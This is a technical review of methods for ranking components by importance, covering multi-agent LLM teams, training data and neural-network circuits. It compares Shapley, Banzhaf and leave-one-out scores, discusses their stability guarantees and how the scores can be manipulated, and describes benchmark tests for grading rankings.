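The teams worked on four benchmarks: PlanCraft (making items in a Minecraft-like game), WorkBench (office requests involving calendars, email and customer records), BrowseComp-Plus (hard questions answered from a fixed set of documents) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The teams had five workers on the first two benchmarks and four on the others. In the main experiments, every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

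The four layouts come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). In the independent layout, each worker attempts the whole task alone. In the decentralised layout, workers share their findings. In the centralised layout, an extra agent called the orchestrator divides up the task, and workers communicate only with it. The hybrid layout has an orchestrator and also lets workers talk to each other.

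Lu and colleagues altered agents in four ways:

| Intervention | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|
| Removal | The team runs without it |
| Judged removal | The team runs normally, then a language model reads the transcripts and predicts whether the task would have succeeded without the agent |
| Model replacement | The agent keeps its role, prompt and tools but runs on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model |
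| Prompt optimisation | The agent keeps its role, model and tools, but an automatic optimiser called GEPA rewrites its prompt |

In this study, a coalition is the set of agents that the researcher has altered, but until now it has meant the set left working. Leave-one-out therefore puts all its weight on the empty coalition, although it still compares the full team with a team in which one agent has changed. The sign is also reversed, because a score is the change in success when an agent is altered. A useful agent therefore gets a negative removal score, and the agent at the top of a removal ranking is the one whose removal reduces success least.

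Each team attempted 100 tasks for scoring and a separate 200 for testing the effect of acting on the scores, with three runs of each. On 100 tasks, a score of 0.01 amounts to one task. The median absolute Shapley score was 0.026 for removal and 0.012 for model replacement, so a typical agent's effect was one to three tasks. Repeating the removal runs on PlanCraft gave coalition success rates that had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 to 0.86 with the first set, so even a perfect substitute for removal would be unlikely to agree with it more closely.

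### Removing the orchestrator and replacing its model

In every centralised and hybrid team, the orchestrator had the most negative removal score, between −0.16 and −0.34. Replacing its model changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03. These teams need an orchestrator, but GPT-OSS-120B fills the role about as well as GPT-5.4 does. In contrast, replacing the Coder's model on LiveCodeBench lowered success in every layout. The Coder is the only agent that can edit the team's program, and its removal scores were −0.62 and −0.64 in the two layouts without an orchestrator.

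To compare how concentrated the scores are, Lu and colleagues used normalised entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the absolute value of agent $i$'s score divided by the sum of all agents' absolute scores. $H$ is 0 if one agent has all the importance and 1 if all $n$ agents have equal amounts. For example, $H$ is 0.54 if an orchestrator has a score of −0.30 and five workers have −0.02 each. The table shows the results for the centralised layout.

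| Benchmark | Shapley, removal | Shapley, replacement | Leave-one-out, removal | Leave-one-out, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.580 | 0.929 | 0.534 | 0.387 |
| WorkBench | 0.739 | 0.933 | 0.794 | 0.678 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.629 | 0.827 | 0.518 | 0.984 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.481 | 0.754 | 0.524 | 0.815 |

Replacement spreads importance more evenly than removal (higher entropy) on all four benchmarks with Shapley values, but removal spreads it more evenly on PlanCraft and WorkBench with leave-one-out. The comparison between removal procedures therefore depends on the coalition distribution. In the hybrid layout, replacement has higher entropy on every benchmark with both Shapley values and leave-one-out.

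High entropy can also mean that no agent mattered much. If replacing a model barely matters, the scores are mostly noise, and noise affects all agents about equally. The replacement scores fit this fairly well, since they were small and 46% of them were positive. Entropy also doesn't show which agents matter, because two opposite rankings can have the same entropy.

Two other studies bear on the orchestrator's role. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that add little content to the final answer but can still make the whole system fail when someone corrupts their output. This supports the distinction between doing the work and keeping the system working. By contrast, *OptAgent* (2026), which tests agents that manage buildings' energy systems, tried all 25 pairings of five orchestrator models with five worker models and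 found that the orchestrator's model affected accuracy most.

The two results on orchestrator models are compatible. The models in OptAgent ranged from GPT-4o-mini down to one with 1.7 billion parameters, a much wider gap in ability than between GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B. In two of OptAgent's three modes, the orchestrator also chose the workers' tools and settings, whereas Lu and colleagues' orchestrator gave only short guidance.

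A replacement model is a reference point, much like the replacement value for a head. Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes on PlanCraft, in a team that ran on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and the leave-one-out rankings varied with the substitute, especially near the bottom. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent's model with it was much like removing the agent. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the weaker model as the reference instead, starting with four modules that all ran on a small Llama model and upgrading them in all 16 combinations. Its Shapley values therefore measure the gain from giving each module a better model, while Lu and colleagues' replacement scores measure the loss from substituting a different one.

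Removal has a further side effect, because later agents read a different conversation when an earlier one is missing. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) calls the resulting change in a later agent's expected reward the ablation bias, $B$, and proves that

$$|B|\le \mathrm{osc}(V)\cdot \mathrm{TV}$$

Here $\mathrm{osc}(V)$ is the gap between the highest and lowest reward the later agent could expect, and $\mathrm{TV}$ measures how much the removal changes what that agent reads, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0.2, the bias is at most 0.2. The bound is useful for an agent whose messages few others read, but much less useful for an orchestrator, whose absence changes nearly everything the workers see.

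### Can a judge predict what removal would do?

Removal requires running every coalition, which cost an average of $264 per layout on PlanCraft. Judged removal cost about $7. The idea of simulating a removal comes from Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*. After a debate among three to five agents, they asked the agents to answer again while disregarding one of the others. They judged the method mainly by whether accuracy moved in the same direction as in a real debate without that agent. In their main experiments, the team's accuracy moved in the same direction in 14 of 18 comparisons, though many changes were smaller than the reported margins of error.

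Lu and colleagues instead had four outside judge models predict the outcome for every coalition, not only those with one agent missing. On PlanCraft, the predictions were wrong for 30% to 52% of tasks, mostly because a judge predicted that a reduced team would succeed when it failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Giving the judge a detailed rubric, having it revise its answer or taking a majority vote of three did not consistently improve the predictions.

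In the centralised layout on PlanCraft, $R^2$ ranged from −11.9 to −39.5. A negative $R^2$ means that the judge's predictions were less accurate than predicting the average success rate for every coalition. All four judges also had negative values in this layout on WorkBench and LiveCodeBench, but two had positive values on BrowseComp-Plus.

Importance scores can be correct even when $R^2$ is very negative. Suppose the coalitions' true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the judge overestimates each by 0.4. Then $R^2 = 1 - 0.16/0.01 = -15$, but the judge still ranks the coalitions correctly. Every importance score is also correct, because a score is the difference between two coalitions' success rates and the constant error cancels. The real judges' errors were not constant, but in the centralised PlanCraft team their rank correlations with removal were 0.67 to 0.80, close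 to the 0.76 to 0.86 between repeated removal runs. In the hybrid team the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.14, so the judges failed to rank those coalitions correctly.

The judges did best on LiveCodeBench, where the answer was obvious because the half of the coalitions without the Coder solve nothing. In the independent layout, $R^2$ reached 0.79 to 0.96. They did worst on BrowseComp-Plus with independent workers, where even the full team succeeded only 4% of the time, and ranked the coalitions largely in reverse order, with correlations around −0.75.

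Other studies found that judges working only from a transcript are unreliable. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a judge divided credit among three agents answering medical questions, and its rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.479 with exact Shapley values. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites a benchmark on which judges identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time, and recommends rerunning the agents from the suspect step instead.

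### When leave-one-out matches the Shapley value

Averaged over benchmarks and layouts, the Spearman correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings ranged from 0.66 for model replacement to 0.82 for removal. Because the rankings are very short, swapping two neighbouring agents lowers a perfect correlation to 0.94 with six agents, 0.9 with five and 0.8 with four. The averages therefore correspond to roughly one or two such swaps.

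An indispensable agent makes the two rules agree more, partly because both put it at the same end of the ranking. If two rankings of six agents put the orchestrator at the same end and order the five workers at random, their average correlation is still 0.43.

The second reason concerns the workers. Here a coalition is again the set of agents left working. If a team of six achieves nothing without its orchestrator and agents join in random order, a worker adds nothing by joining before the orchestrator. Workers can score only when they join after it, and by then the team tends to be nearly full. A third of the Shapley weight that still counts for a worker therefore falls on the coalition with everyone else present, the only one leave-one-out uses. That share would be a fifth if the orchestrator were always there. Lu and colleagues tested this by recomputing the Shapley values with the indispensable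 agent permanently present, and the correlation between Shapley and leave-one-out scores among the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

Redundancy has the opposite effect, as in the four-component example, because leave-one-out gives interchangeable agents almost no credit. On WorkBench, two of the five workers have the same role, handling customer records and email. Under removal, the correlation between the two rules was 0.50 in the independent layout and 0.10 in the decentralised one, but 0.90 in the centralised layout, where the orchestrator stabilises the ranking.

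Leave-one-out gave most of the WorkBench agents scores near zero, not just the two with the duplicated role, so the duplication cannot be the whole explanation. When scores are that close together, noise largely determines their order. But the low agreement recurred when Lu and colleagues ran the same team on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.10. They also repeated the PlanCraft experiments with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and the BrowseComp-Plus ones with GPT-5-mini. Across these three alternative models, leave-one-out and Shapley chose the same top agent in 39 of 47 settings. The main pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to GPT-5.4, though each benchmark had only one alternative model.

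*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* independently compared leave-one-out with exact Shapley values, using three agents and 50 medical questions, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.575. This is roughly in line with Lu and colleagues, since Kendall correlations tend to be lower than Spearman ones (swapping two adjacent items in a list of three gives 0.33 by Kendall and 0.5 by Spearman). The correlation is still surprisingly low given that the agents worked separately on different parts of each question, which should keep interactions between them small. Some of the disagreement may come from small-scale redundancy, when two agents satisfy the same marking criterion, and noise in the marking may account for the rest.

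Lu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They altered agents one after another in the order each ranking gave, and averaged the success rate over every stage, from no agents altered to all of them. Leave-one-out's average was only 0.004 below Shapley's, compared with a typical average of 0.38, and it used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. However, this measure understates the differences between rankings, because every ranking gives the same result at the first and last stages, which are two of the six stages in a team of five. For someone who plans to alter only one agent, the relevant result is the one at the second stage, when one agent has been altered.

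### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

Lu and colleagues varied the metric in MDTeamGPT, a system in which a triage doctor assigns a case to specialists, a lead physician summarises their discussion, and reviewers check the reasoning and safety. They computed leave-one-out scores for diagnostic accuracy and for ethics by replacing each agent's model, GPT-5-mini, with Qwen 3.5 (27B). The agents' rankings on the two metrics were almost opposite.

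| Agent replaced | Change in accuracy | Change in ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reviewer | −0.010 | −0.08 |
| Specialist | A modest fall | +0.06 |

The accuracy scores come from 100 multiple-choice questions, so the safety reviewer's score of −0.010 corresponds to a difference of one question. An accuracy ranking based on differences this small could easily change with another sample. The ethics scores come from a different set of 200 questions, half of them open-ended and marked by a language model. The comparison therefore changes the inputs as well as the metric, and some agents may matter more for one kind of question. To isolate the effect of the metric, a researcher would have to score the same answers for both accuracy and ethics.

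The ethics scores were still useful for choosing which agents to change. Replacing the models of the specialist, the triage doctor and the reasoning reviewer raised the system's ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. This gain was smaller than the specialist's score alone would suggest, so the effects do not add up. When Lu and colleagues instead removed three agents, again in order of their ethics scores, the system's ethics score fell by 4.6 points.

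### Scoring by one intervention and acting by another

As the medical team shows, a team can need a role but have the wrong model in it. A similar mismatch arises when developers use removal scores to decide whose prompt to improve. Every five trading days, the system in Xia and colleagues' *HiveMind* finds the agent with the lowest Shapley value under removal and adds lessons from that agent's recent successes and failures to its prompt. In late 2024, this raised the return on Meta shares from 4.4% to 13.7%. But the paper compares the method with an unoptimised team and some standard trading strategies, not with other ways of choosing the agent.

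Lu and colleagues compared two rankings of agents, one by removal-based Shapley values, as Xia and colleagues use, and one by how much optimising each agent's prompt improved the team. The table gives the average success rate after optimising only the prompt of the top-ranked agent in each ranking.

| How the agent was chosen | Success |
|---|---|
| Shapley value under removal | 44.2% |
| Leave-one-out with optimised prompts | 48.0% |
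| Shapley value with optimised prompts | 49.1% |

The choice of intervention made a difference of 4 to 5 points, and the choice of coalition distribution only about 1. The intervention mattered most on WorkBench, where optimising one prompt raised success by 11 points when the prompt was chosen using prompt-based leave-one-out and by 4 when it was chosen using removal scores. The two methods can give different results when an essential agent has little room to improve. On LiveCodeBench, removing the Coder destroys the team's performance, but optimising its prompt adds only 0.02 to 0.03 because it already does its job well.

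The comparison somewhat favours prompt-based scoring, which measures the same change the developer is about to make but requires an optimised prompt for every agent before it can rank them. Removal scores need no new prompts, so they can guide a developer who wants to optimise only one agent's prompt. A developer who already has all the new prompts can still gain from using only some of them. On PlanCraft, teams with three optimised prompts succeeded 44.2% of the time, against 41.5% with all of them, and used 25% fewer tokens.

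Removal scores are a more natural guide to which agent to remove. Removing the agent with the lowest leave-one-out score maintained or improved success in 12 of 16 combinations of benchmark and layout. On WorkBench it raised success by 3.5 points and cut token use by 26.5%, but on BrowseComp-Plus success fell. Other results also suggest that using fewer agents can help. Kim and colleagues, who designed the four layouts, found that all of them did 39% to 70% worse on PlanCraft than a single agent with the same total computing budget.

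For prompts, neither Xia and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues compared the agents they chose with an agent picked at random. Removal scores led to worse choices than prompt-based scores, but it is unknown whether those choices were better than random ones.

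## Can any scoring rule guarantee a stable ranking?

No scoring rule can keep a ranking fixed under every change of setting, but some have proofs that limited changes cannot reorder certain components. Most of this theory comes from data valuation, which scores a model's training examples. There, $v(S)$ is usually the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in $S$.

The theorems also apply to heads, features or agents, because $v$ in them is just a list of $2^n$ numbers, one for each coalition, whatever those numbers measure, but the experimental results do not, because they depend on how $v$ behaves. Training a network twice on the same examples gives different accuracies because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, whereas replacing the same heads in a trained model with the same values on the same prompts gives the same result every time. The trained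 model's scores vary for other reasons, such as the choice of prompts, and new prompts tend to shift the values of many coalitions together instead of adding separate noise to each.

### How far can $v$ change before two components swap?

Randomness in training can make data values almost useless for ranking. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) scored 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs with different random seeds. The average Spearman correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley values, but 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

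To see why the rules differ, compare components $i$ and $j$ alongside each coalition $S$ that contains neither. For any semivalue with weights $w_s$,

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} c_s\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr],\qquad c_s=w_s+w_{s+1}$$

The weights $c_s$ are never negative and add up to 1 over all coalitions $S$, so the difference between two scores is a weighted average of direct comparisons.

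Wang and Jia call a pair clearly separated if $i$ beats $j$ by at least $\tau$ on average at every coalition size. The *safety margin* is the size of the smallest change to $v$ that could make such a pair tie or swap. Size here is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all coalitions. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. The last three columns give the margins in units of $\tau$.

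| Rule | Safety margin | 6 components | 20 components | 144 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $\tau$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | $\tau(n-1)\Big/\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{s}^{-1}}$ | 3.1 | 13 | 101 |
| Banzhaf | $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$ | 4 | 512 | $2.4\times10^{21}$ |

The proof finds the smallest change to $v$ that closes the gap between $i$ and $j$. Suppose $i$ beats $j$ by exactly $\tau$ in every comparison. The gap is then $\tau$ under every semivalue, because the weights add up to 1. The smallest change that closes it alters $v$ most where $c_s$ is largest. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on one comparison, so changing two values of $v$ is enough. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no other weights require a larger change than equal weights do. Banzhaf gives equal weights. So do some semivalues that treat odd and even coalition sizes differently, but Wang and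 Jia see no natural reason to use those.

The published margins are too large by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Under leave-one-out, a gap of $\tau$ closes if $v(N\setminus\{j\})$ falls by $\tau/2$ and $v(N\setminus\{i\})$ rises by $\tau/2$. This change has Euclidean length $\tau/\sqrt2$, but the published margin is $\tau$. The same factor applies to every rule, so Banzhaf still has the largest margin.

The Banzhaf margin is very large for 144 components, but the length of a change in $v$ also grows with the number of coalitions. If $v$ changes by a typical (root-mean-square) amount $\sigma$ per coalition, the change has length $\sigma\,2^{n/2}$. With the factor of $\sqrt2$ corrected, the Banzhaf guarantee holds only while $\sigma$ is below about $0.35\tau$, whether there are six components or 144.

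A new replacement value can easily exceed that limit. In Li and Janson's IOI comparison, using zeros instead of optimal constants changed $v$ after a single removal by an average of about 16 times the original average score. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an even larger disruption on a copying task. Scores from zeroing a head's output before the attention block mixes the heads had a Pearson correlation of only 0.057 with scores from zeroing the same channels after the mixing, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. Zeroing after the mixing is an easy coding error to make, not a reasonable alternative, because it doesn't isolate one head.

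The guarantee also excludes pairs whose order can change with the coalition distribution. If $i$ beats $j$ at every coalition size, every semivalue ranks $i$ above $j$, so changing the distribution cannot reorder them. In the earlier four-component example, A beats C by 8.5 when B and D are both absent but loses by 3.5 when either is present, so the theorem doesn't cover that pair.

The margin also excludes the sampling error in estimated scores. Wang and Jia reduce this error with few runs. They sample random coalitions that include each component with probability ½, then subtract the average of $v$ over the runs without $i$ from the average over the runs with $i$. Every run contributes to every component's score, so the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of components. Wang and Jia show that this difference of averages cannot produce Shapley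 values under any coalition distribution.

Real noise may not resemble the worst case. In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023), Li and Yu found that weighted Banzhaf values, which include each component with a probability other than ½, were sometimes more robust than the Banzhaf value. This is compatible with the theorem, because a rule with a smaller worst-case margin can do better if the noise falls on coalitions to which it gives little weight.

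A ranking can also be stable because it ignores information, as alphabetical order does. Banzhaf scoring of 144 heads gives almost no weight to coalitions of fewer than 60, so those coalitions can't noticeably change the ranking, even if redundant heads show their effects only there. In Wang and Jia's own results, Banzhaf was the more stable rule but sometimes less useful than Shapley. They used data values to find deliberately mislabelled training examples in 13 datasets and measured success by F1 score, which is high only when a method finds most of the mislabelled examples and raises few false alarms. Banzhaf did better than Shapley on eight datasets, equally well on one and worse on four. On a fraud dataset, Banzhaf scored 0.47 and Shapley 0.65.

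### Mixing two metrics

A change of metric is easier to analyse when the new metric is a weighted average of two old ones, because semivalues are linear in $v$:

$$\phi_i\bigl(t\,v_1+(1-t)\,v_2\bigr)=t\,\phi_i(v_1)+(1-t)\,\phi_i(v_2)$$

A researcher who has scores for both metrics can therefore calculate the scores for any mixture without running the model again. The same equation applies when $v_1$ and $v_2$ come from two sets of prompts.

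Suppose component A scores 3 on the first metric and 1 on the second, B scores 2 and 2.5, and C scores 1 and 2.

| Weight on the first metric | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | A and B tie |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | B, A, C |
| 1/3 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 1.67 | A and C tie |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | B, C, A |

As the first metric loses weight, A falls behind B at 0.6 and behind C at one third. B always beats C, because it does so on both metrics. In general, if component $i$ has scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ on the two metrics, then $i$ and $j$ swap at

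$$t^*=\frac{b_j-b_i}{(a_i-a_j)+(b_j-b_i)}$$

This value lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if the two metrics rank the pair in opposite orders. So if both metrics rank a pair in the same order, every mixture of them keeps that order, under any semivalue.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses the least core, which chooses scores that add up to $v(N)$ and minimize the largest amount by which any coalition's total score falls short of its value. This rule is not linear, so its scores for a mixture of value functions need not equal the same mixture of its scores for each function. The paper derives conditions under which semivalue scores must differ from least-core scores by at least a given amount.

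In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) turn the swap points into a measure of robustness. They plot each scored item as a point whose coordinates are its scores under the two metrics. A mixture of the metrics is a direction on this plot, and an item's score under that mixture depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Two items swap ranks when the direction is at right angles to the line between their points. In the example, A and B swap at 33.7° from the first metric's axis, and A and C swap at 63.4°. B and C swap only at 116.6°, which would require a negative weight on the first metric.

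The measure, $R_p$, is the average angle through which the direction must turn before $p$ pairs have swapped, divided by 45°, the largest average possible. A value near 1 means that it takes a large change of metric to cause $p$ swaps, and a value near 0 means that a tiny change is enough. In the example, the average angle to the first swap is 18.3°, so $R_1$ is 0.41.

This average covers the full circle, including directions with negative weights, which make little sense for someone balancing two measures of quality. The swap points 0.6 and 1/3 are more informative for that purpose. Negative weights are reasonable in Tamine and colleagues' main application, where the two base quantities are the share of test examples a classifier correctly labels positive and the share it labels positive, correctly or not. Accuracy gives the second quantity a negative weight.

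Tamine and colleagues scored 100 training examples from each of eight datasets by accuracy and by F1. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings.

| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

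On the credit data, switching from accuracy to F1 reverses more pairs than it preserves under Shapley, though both metrics are standard measures of the same classifier. Banzhaf rankings agree better on every dataset except Pol. Banzhaf also had the highest $R_p$ in almost every test, including additional tests with regression and with more than two classes.

Banzhaf's advantage probably comes from its focus on medium-sized coalitions. On the Titanic data, the two base quantities agreed most about an example's contribution to coalitions of that size. On the breast-cancer data, they agreed about equally well at every size, and the scoring rules were about equally robust. The advantage therefore depends on the coalition sizes at which the metrics agree, and nobody has shown that metrics for attention heads agree most at medium sizes.

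Many changes of metric are not mixtures. F1 is a ratio, so Tamine and colleagues approximate it with a linear formula, and their analysis of classification metrics leaves out log-loss. Probability and accuracy are not linear mixtures of logit differences either. In the earlier example of a confident model, component U ranks first by logit difference and W ranks first by probability, and reweighting the logit-difference scores would not reveal this change. The researcher has to recompute $v$ from the model's outputs, which needs no new runs if those outputs were saved.

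### Several defensible versions of $v$

Even with the data and the model settled, $v$ still depends on decisions that the task leaves open. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, varied three of these, one at a time, on three classification and two regression tasks:

- **Very small coalitions.** A model may be impossible to train properly on a handful of examples. An analyst can treat coalitions below some size as if they had produced an untrained model. Diehl and Wilson moved this cut-off between zero and 10% of the dataset.
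- **The scale of the error.** Mean squared error and its square root always rank two models in the same order, so choosing between models gives no reason to prefer either.
- **The cost of mistakes.** They varied the penalty for false alarms from 1 to 1.5 times the reward for correct detections.

Each decision substantially changed the rank of the median example. If an analyst discards the lowest-ranked 10% of examples, the choice of $v$ determines whether 2% to 5% of all examples are kept, a large share of the 10% discarded. On the credit dataset, the median example's Shapley payout could also change by about five times the average payout, depending only on how small coalitions are treated.

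Shapley rankings were especially sensitive to that treatment because about a tenth of the Shapley weight falls on coalitions smaller than a tenth of the dataset. With 100 examples, less than a billionth of the Banzhaf weight falls on them, and Banzhaf rankings barely changed. For the other two decisions, Banzhaf was about as unstable as Shapley. Researchers who score components face a similar problem when they decide what $v$ should be for a system with nearly every component missing, as Xia and colleagues did for their trading agents.

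Leave-one-out avoids two of the three problems. It never uses small coalitions, and it ranks components only by the order of the values $v(N\setminus\{i\})$, which no increasing rescaling of $v$ can alter. Shapley and Banzhaf rankings can change under such a rescaling. Suppose the components are $i$, $j$ and $k$, with $v(\{i\})=9$, $v(\{j\})=1$, $v(\{i,k\})=81$ and $v(\{j,k\})=100$. Replacing $j$ with $i$ changes $v$ by +8 without $k$ and by −19 with $k$, so $j$ ranks higher under both scores. If the metric is the square root of $v$, the changes become +2 and −1, and $i$ ranks higher.

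The protection applies only when the researcher rescales the final average. Converting logit differences to probabilities rescales each prompt's result before averaging, so U and W can swap ranks even under leave-one-out.

This freedom also makes scores easy to manipulate. Someone who has run the coalitions can recompute the scores under every defensible $v$ and publish the version that most favours a chosen group. Diehl and Wilson show that this search can take few calculations even when there are many versions, because a group's total score is a sum of separate parts for each coalition size. If there are two possible treatments at each of ten sizes, a manipulator can choose the more favourable one at each size, which takes 20 calculations instead of 1,024. An honest researcher can use the same search to find out how far a score could move.

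### Guarantees for circuits

Two papers from February 2026 prove stability results for the internal parts of networks. Both concern circuits, so their results cover which components a circuit contains or how well it works, not how the components rank.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, protect a circuit against small edits to the dataset. Their method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component joins the circuit if it appears in more than a share $q$ of the runs, and the method leaves out components without a clear result. The certified number of edits is

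$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-q)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

With $p=0.6$ and $q=0.95$, $r$ is 1. A random deletion removes the one edited example 60% of the time, and the algorithm then runs on the same data as before the edit. The edit can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 40 percentage points, so a share of 95% can fall only to 55%, which is still a majority.

The published theorem is stronger than this argument supports, because it states that the component would still pass the original threshold. A component that appears in every run could fall to 60% after one edit, which is below a 95% threshold. The majority result is still useful, but certifying 59 edits, the largest number the paper reports, requires each run to leave out almost 99% of the examples.

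On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached full accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges, while the uncertified method needed 30%. The guarantee assumes a fixed circuit-finding algorithm, including its replacement values and metric, so it does not apply if a researcher changes either.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to a guarantee about replacement values. They use a program that proves bounds on a network's output to check a circuit against every activation the removed components could produce over a continuous region of inputs. A certified circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full model's output for all of these activations. When an ordinary search replaced removed activations with zeros, only 38% to 58% of the circuits it found passed this check, depending on the dataset. When it used means, 33% to 63% passed.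 The certified circuits were about the same size as those from the ordinary search.

These proofs are slow. In small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, finding one certified circuit took about 90 minutes, while the ordinary search took a fraction of a second. Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision networks and acknowledge that current verification tools can't handle the largest models. The certificate also covers only replacement values from the chosen region, which may not include zero.

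A certificate also does not make the circuit unique. Hadad and colleagues describe a six-node toy network in which one node alone reproduces the full output exactly, and so does a pair of other nodes. Two researchers could therefore find perfectly faithful circuits that share no components.

### When a tie is the only stable answer

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated input features can simultaneously match the model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely more on the first and an equally good one more on the second. The ranking must then change between the models, contradict one of them, or leave the two features tied. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets it surveyed.

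The theorem concerns retrained models, but the same argument applies to one model scored in two settings. In the earlier two-head model, P ranks above Q under zero ablation and below it under mean ablation. No single ranking that places one above the other can be correct for both settings, whatever the coalition weights.

For retrained models, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where no clear difference remains. Averaging across settings works less well. The average of the zero- and mean-ablation scores is 12.5 for P and 4 for Q, so P ranks first, but only because zero ablation produces larger numbers than mean ablation.

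## Can a test show which ranking is right?

Researchers have several tests for grading a ranking. Nearly all of them remove components and measure what changes, which is also how the scores are computed. Each of these tests therefore has its own removal procedure, set of coalitions and metric, and rankings from scores computed with the same choices tend to do better on it.

### How the tests work

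Deletion and insertion curves come from research on image classifiers. *RISE* (2018) proposed them to grade maps of which pixels matter. For deletion, the tester removes pixels from most to least important and tracks the probability of the class. For insertion, the tester starts with an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked of $n$ components, the areas under the two curves are approximately

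$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}v(N\setminus T_k),\qquad \text{Insertion}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}v(T_k)$$

A good ranking has a small deletion area, because performance collapses early, and a large insertion area. The metric can vary. For example, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces the class probability with the similarity between the original detection and the model's output on the partly hidden image.

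Ghorbani and Zou reported the drop after removing the top $k$ filters for $k = 10$ and $k = 20$. Each drop is a single point on the deletion curve, and the choice of $k$ can determine which method scores best. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared three methods. The curve for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs, fell by far the most steeply at first and then levelled off.

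The correlation test that Shah and colleagues applied to COAR, their regression method, takes account of the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Over random coalitions $S$, the correlation is

$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(v(S),\ \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)$$

A classifier may fail on an image with pixels removed because those pixels were important or because it has never seen such an image. To address this, ROAR (remove and retrain), introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the modified images and measures its accuracy. It repeats the training five times for each ranking method and each amount removed.

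Retraining, however, changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR evaluates new models, so its results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original model uses. If several inputs are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry an importance map is. For heads and neurons, a test with retraining would suit an engineer who plans to prune a model and train it further, but it would reveal little about how the current model works.

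*MIB* grades circuits of many sizes in four steps:

1. Score every edge or node, and keep the highest-scoring ones at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model.
2. Replace everything outside each circuit with its activation on a paired prompt.
3. Compute the faithfulness of each circuit $C$, $f(C)=\dfrac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$, where $m$ is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the paired prompt's answer.
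4. Plot $f$ against circuit size $k$, as a share of the model, and compute two areas:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

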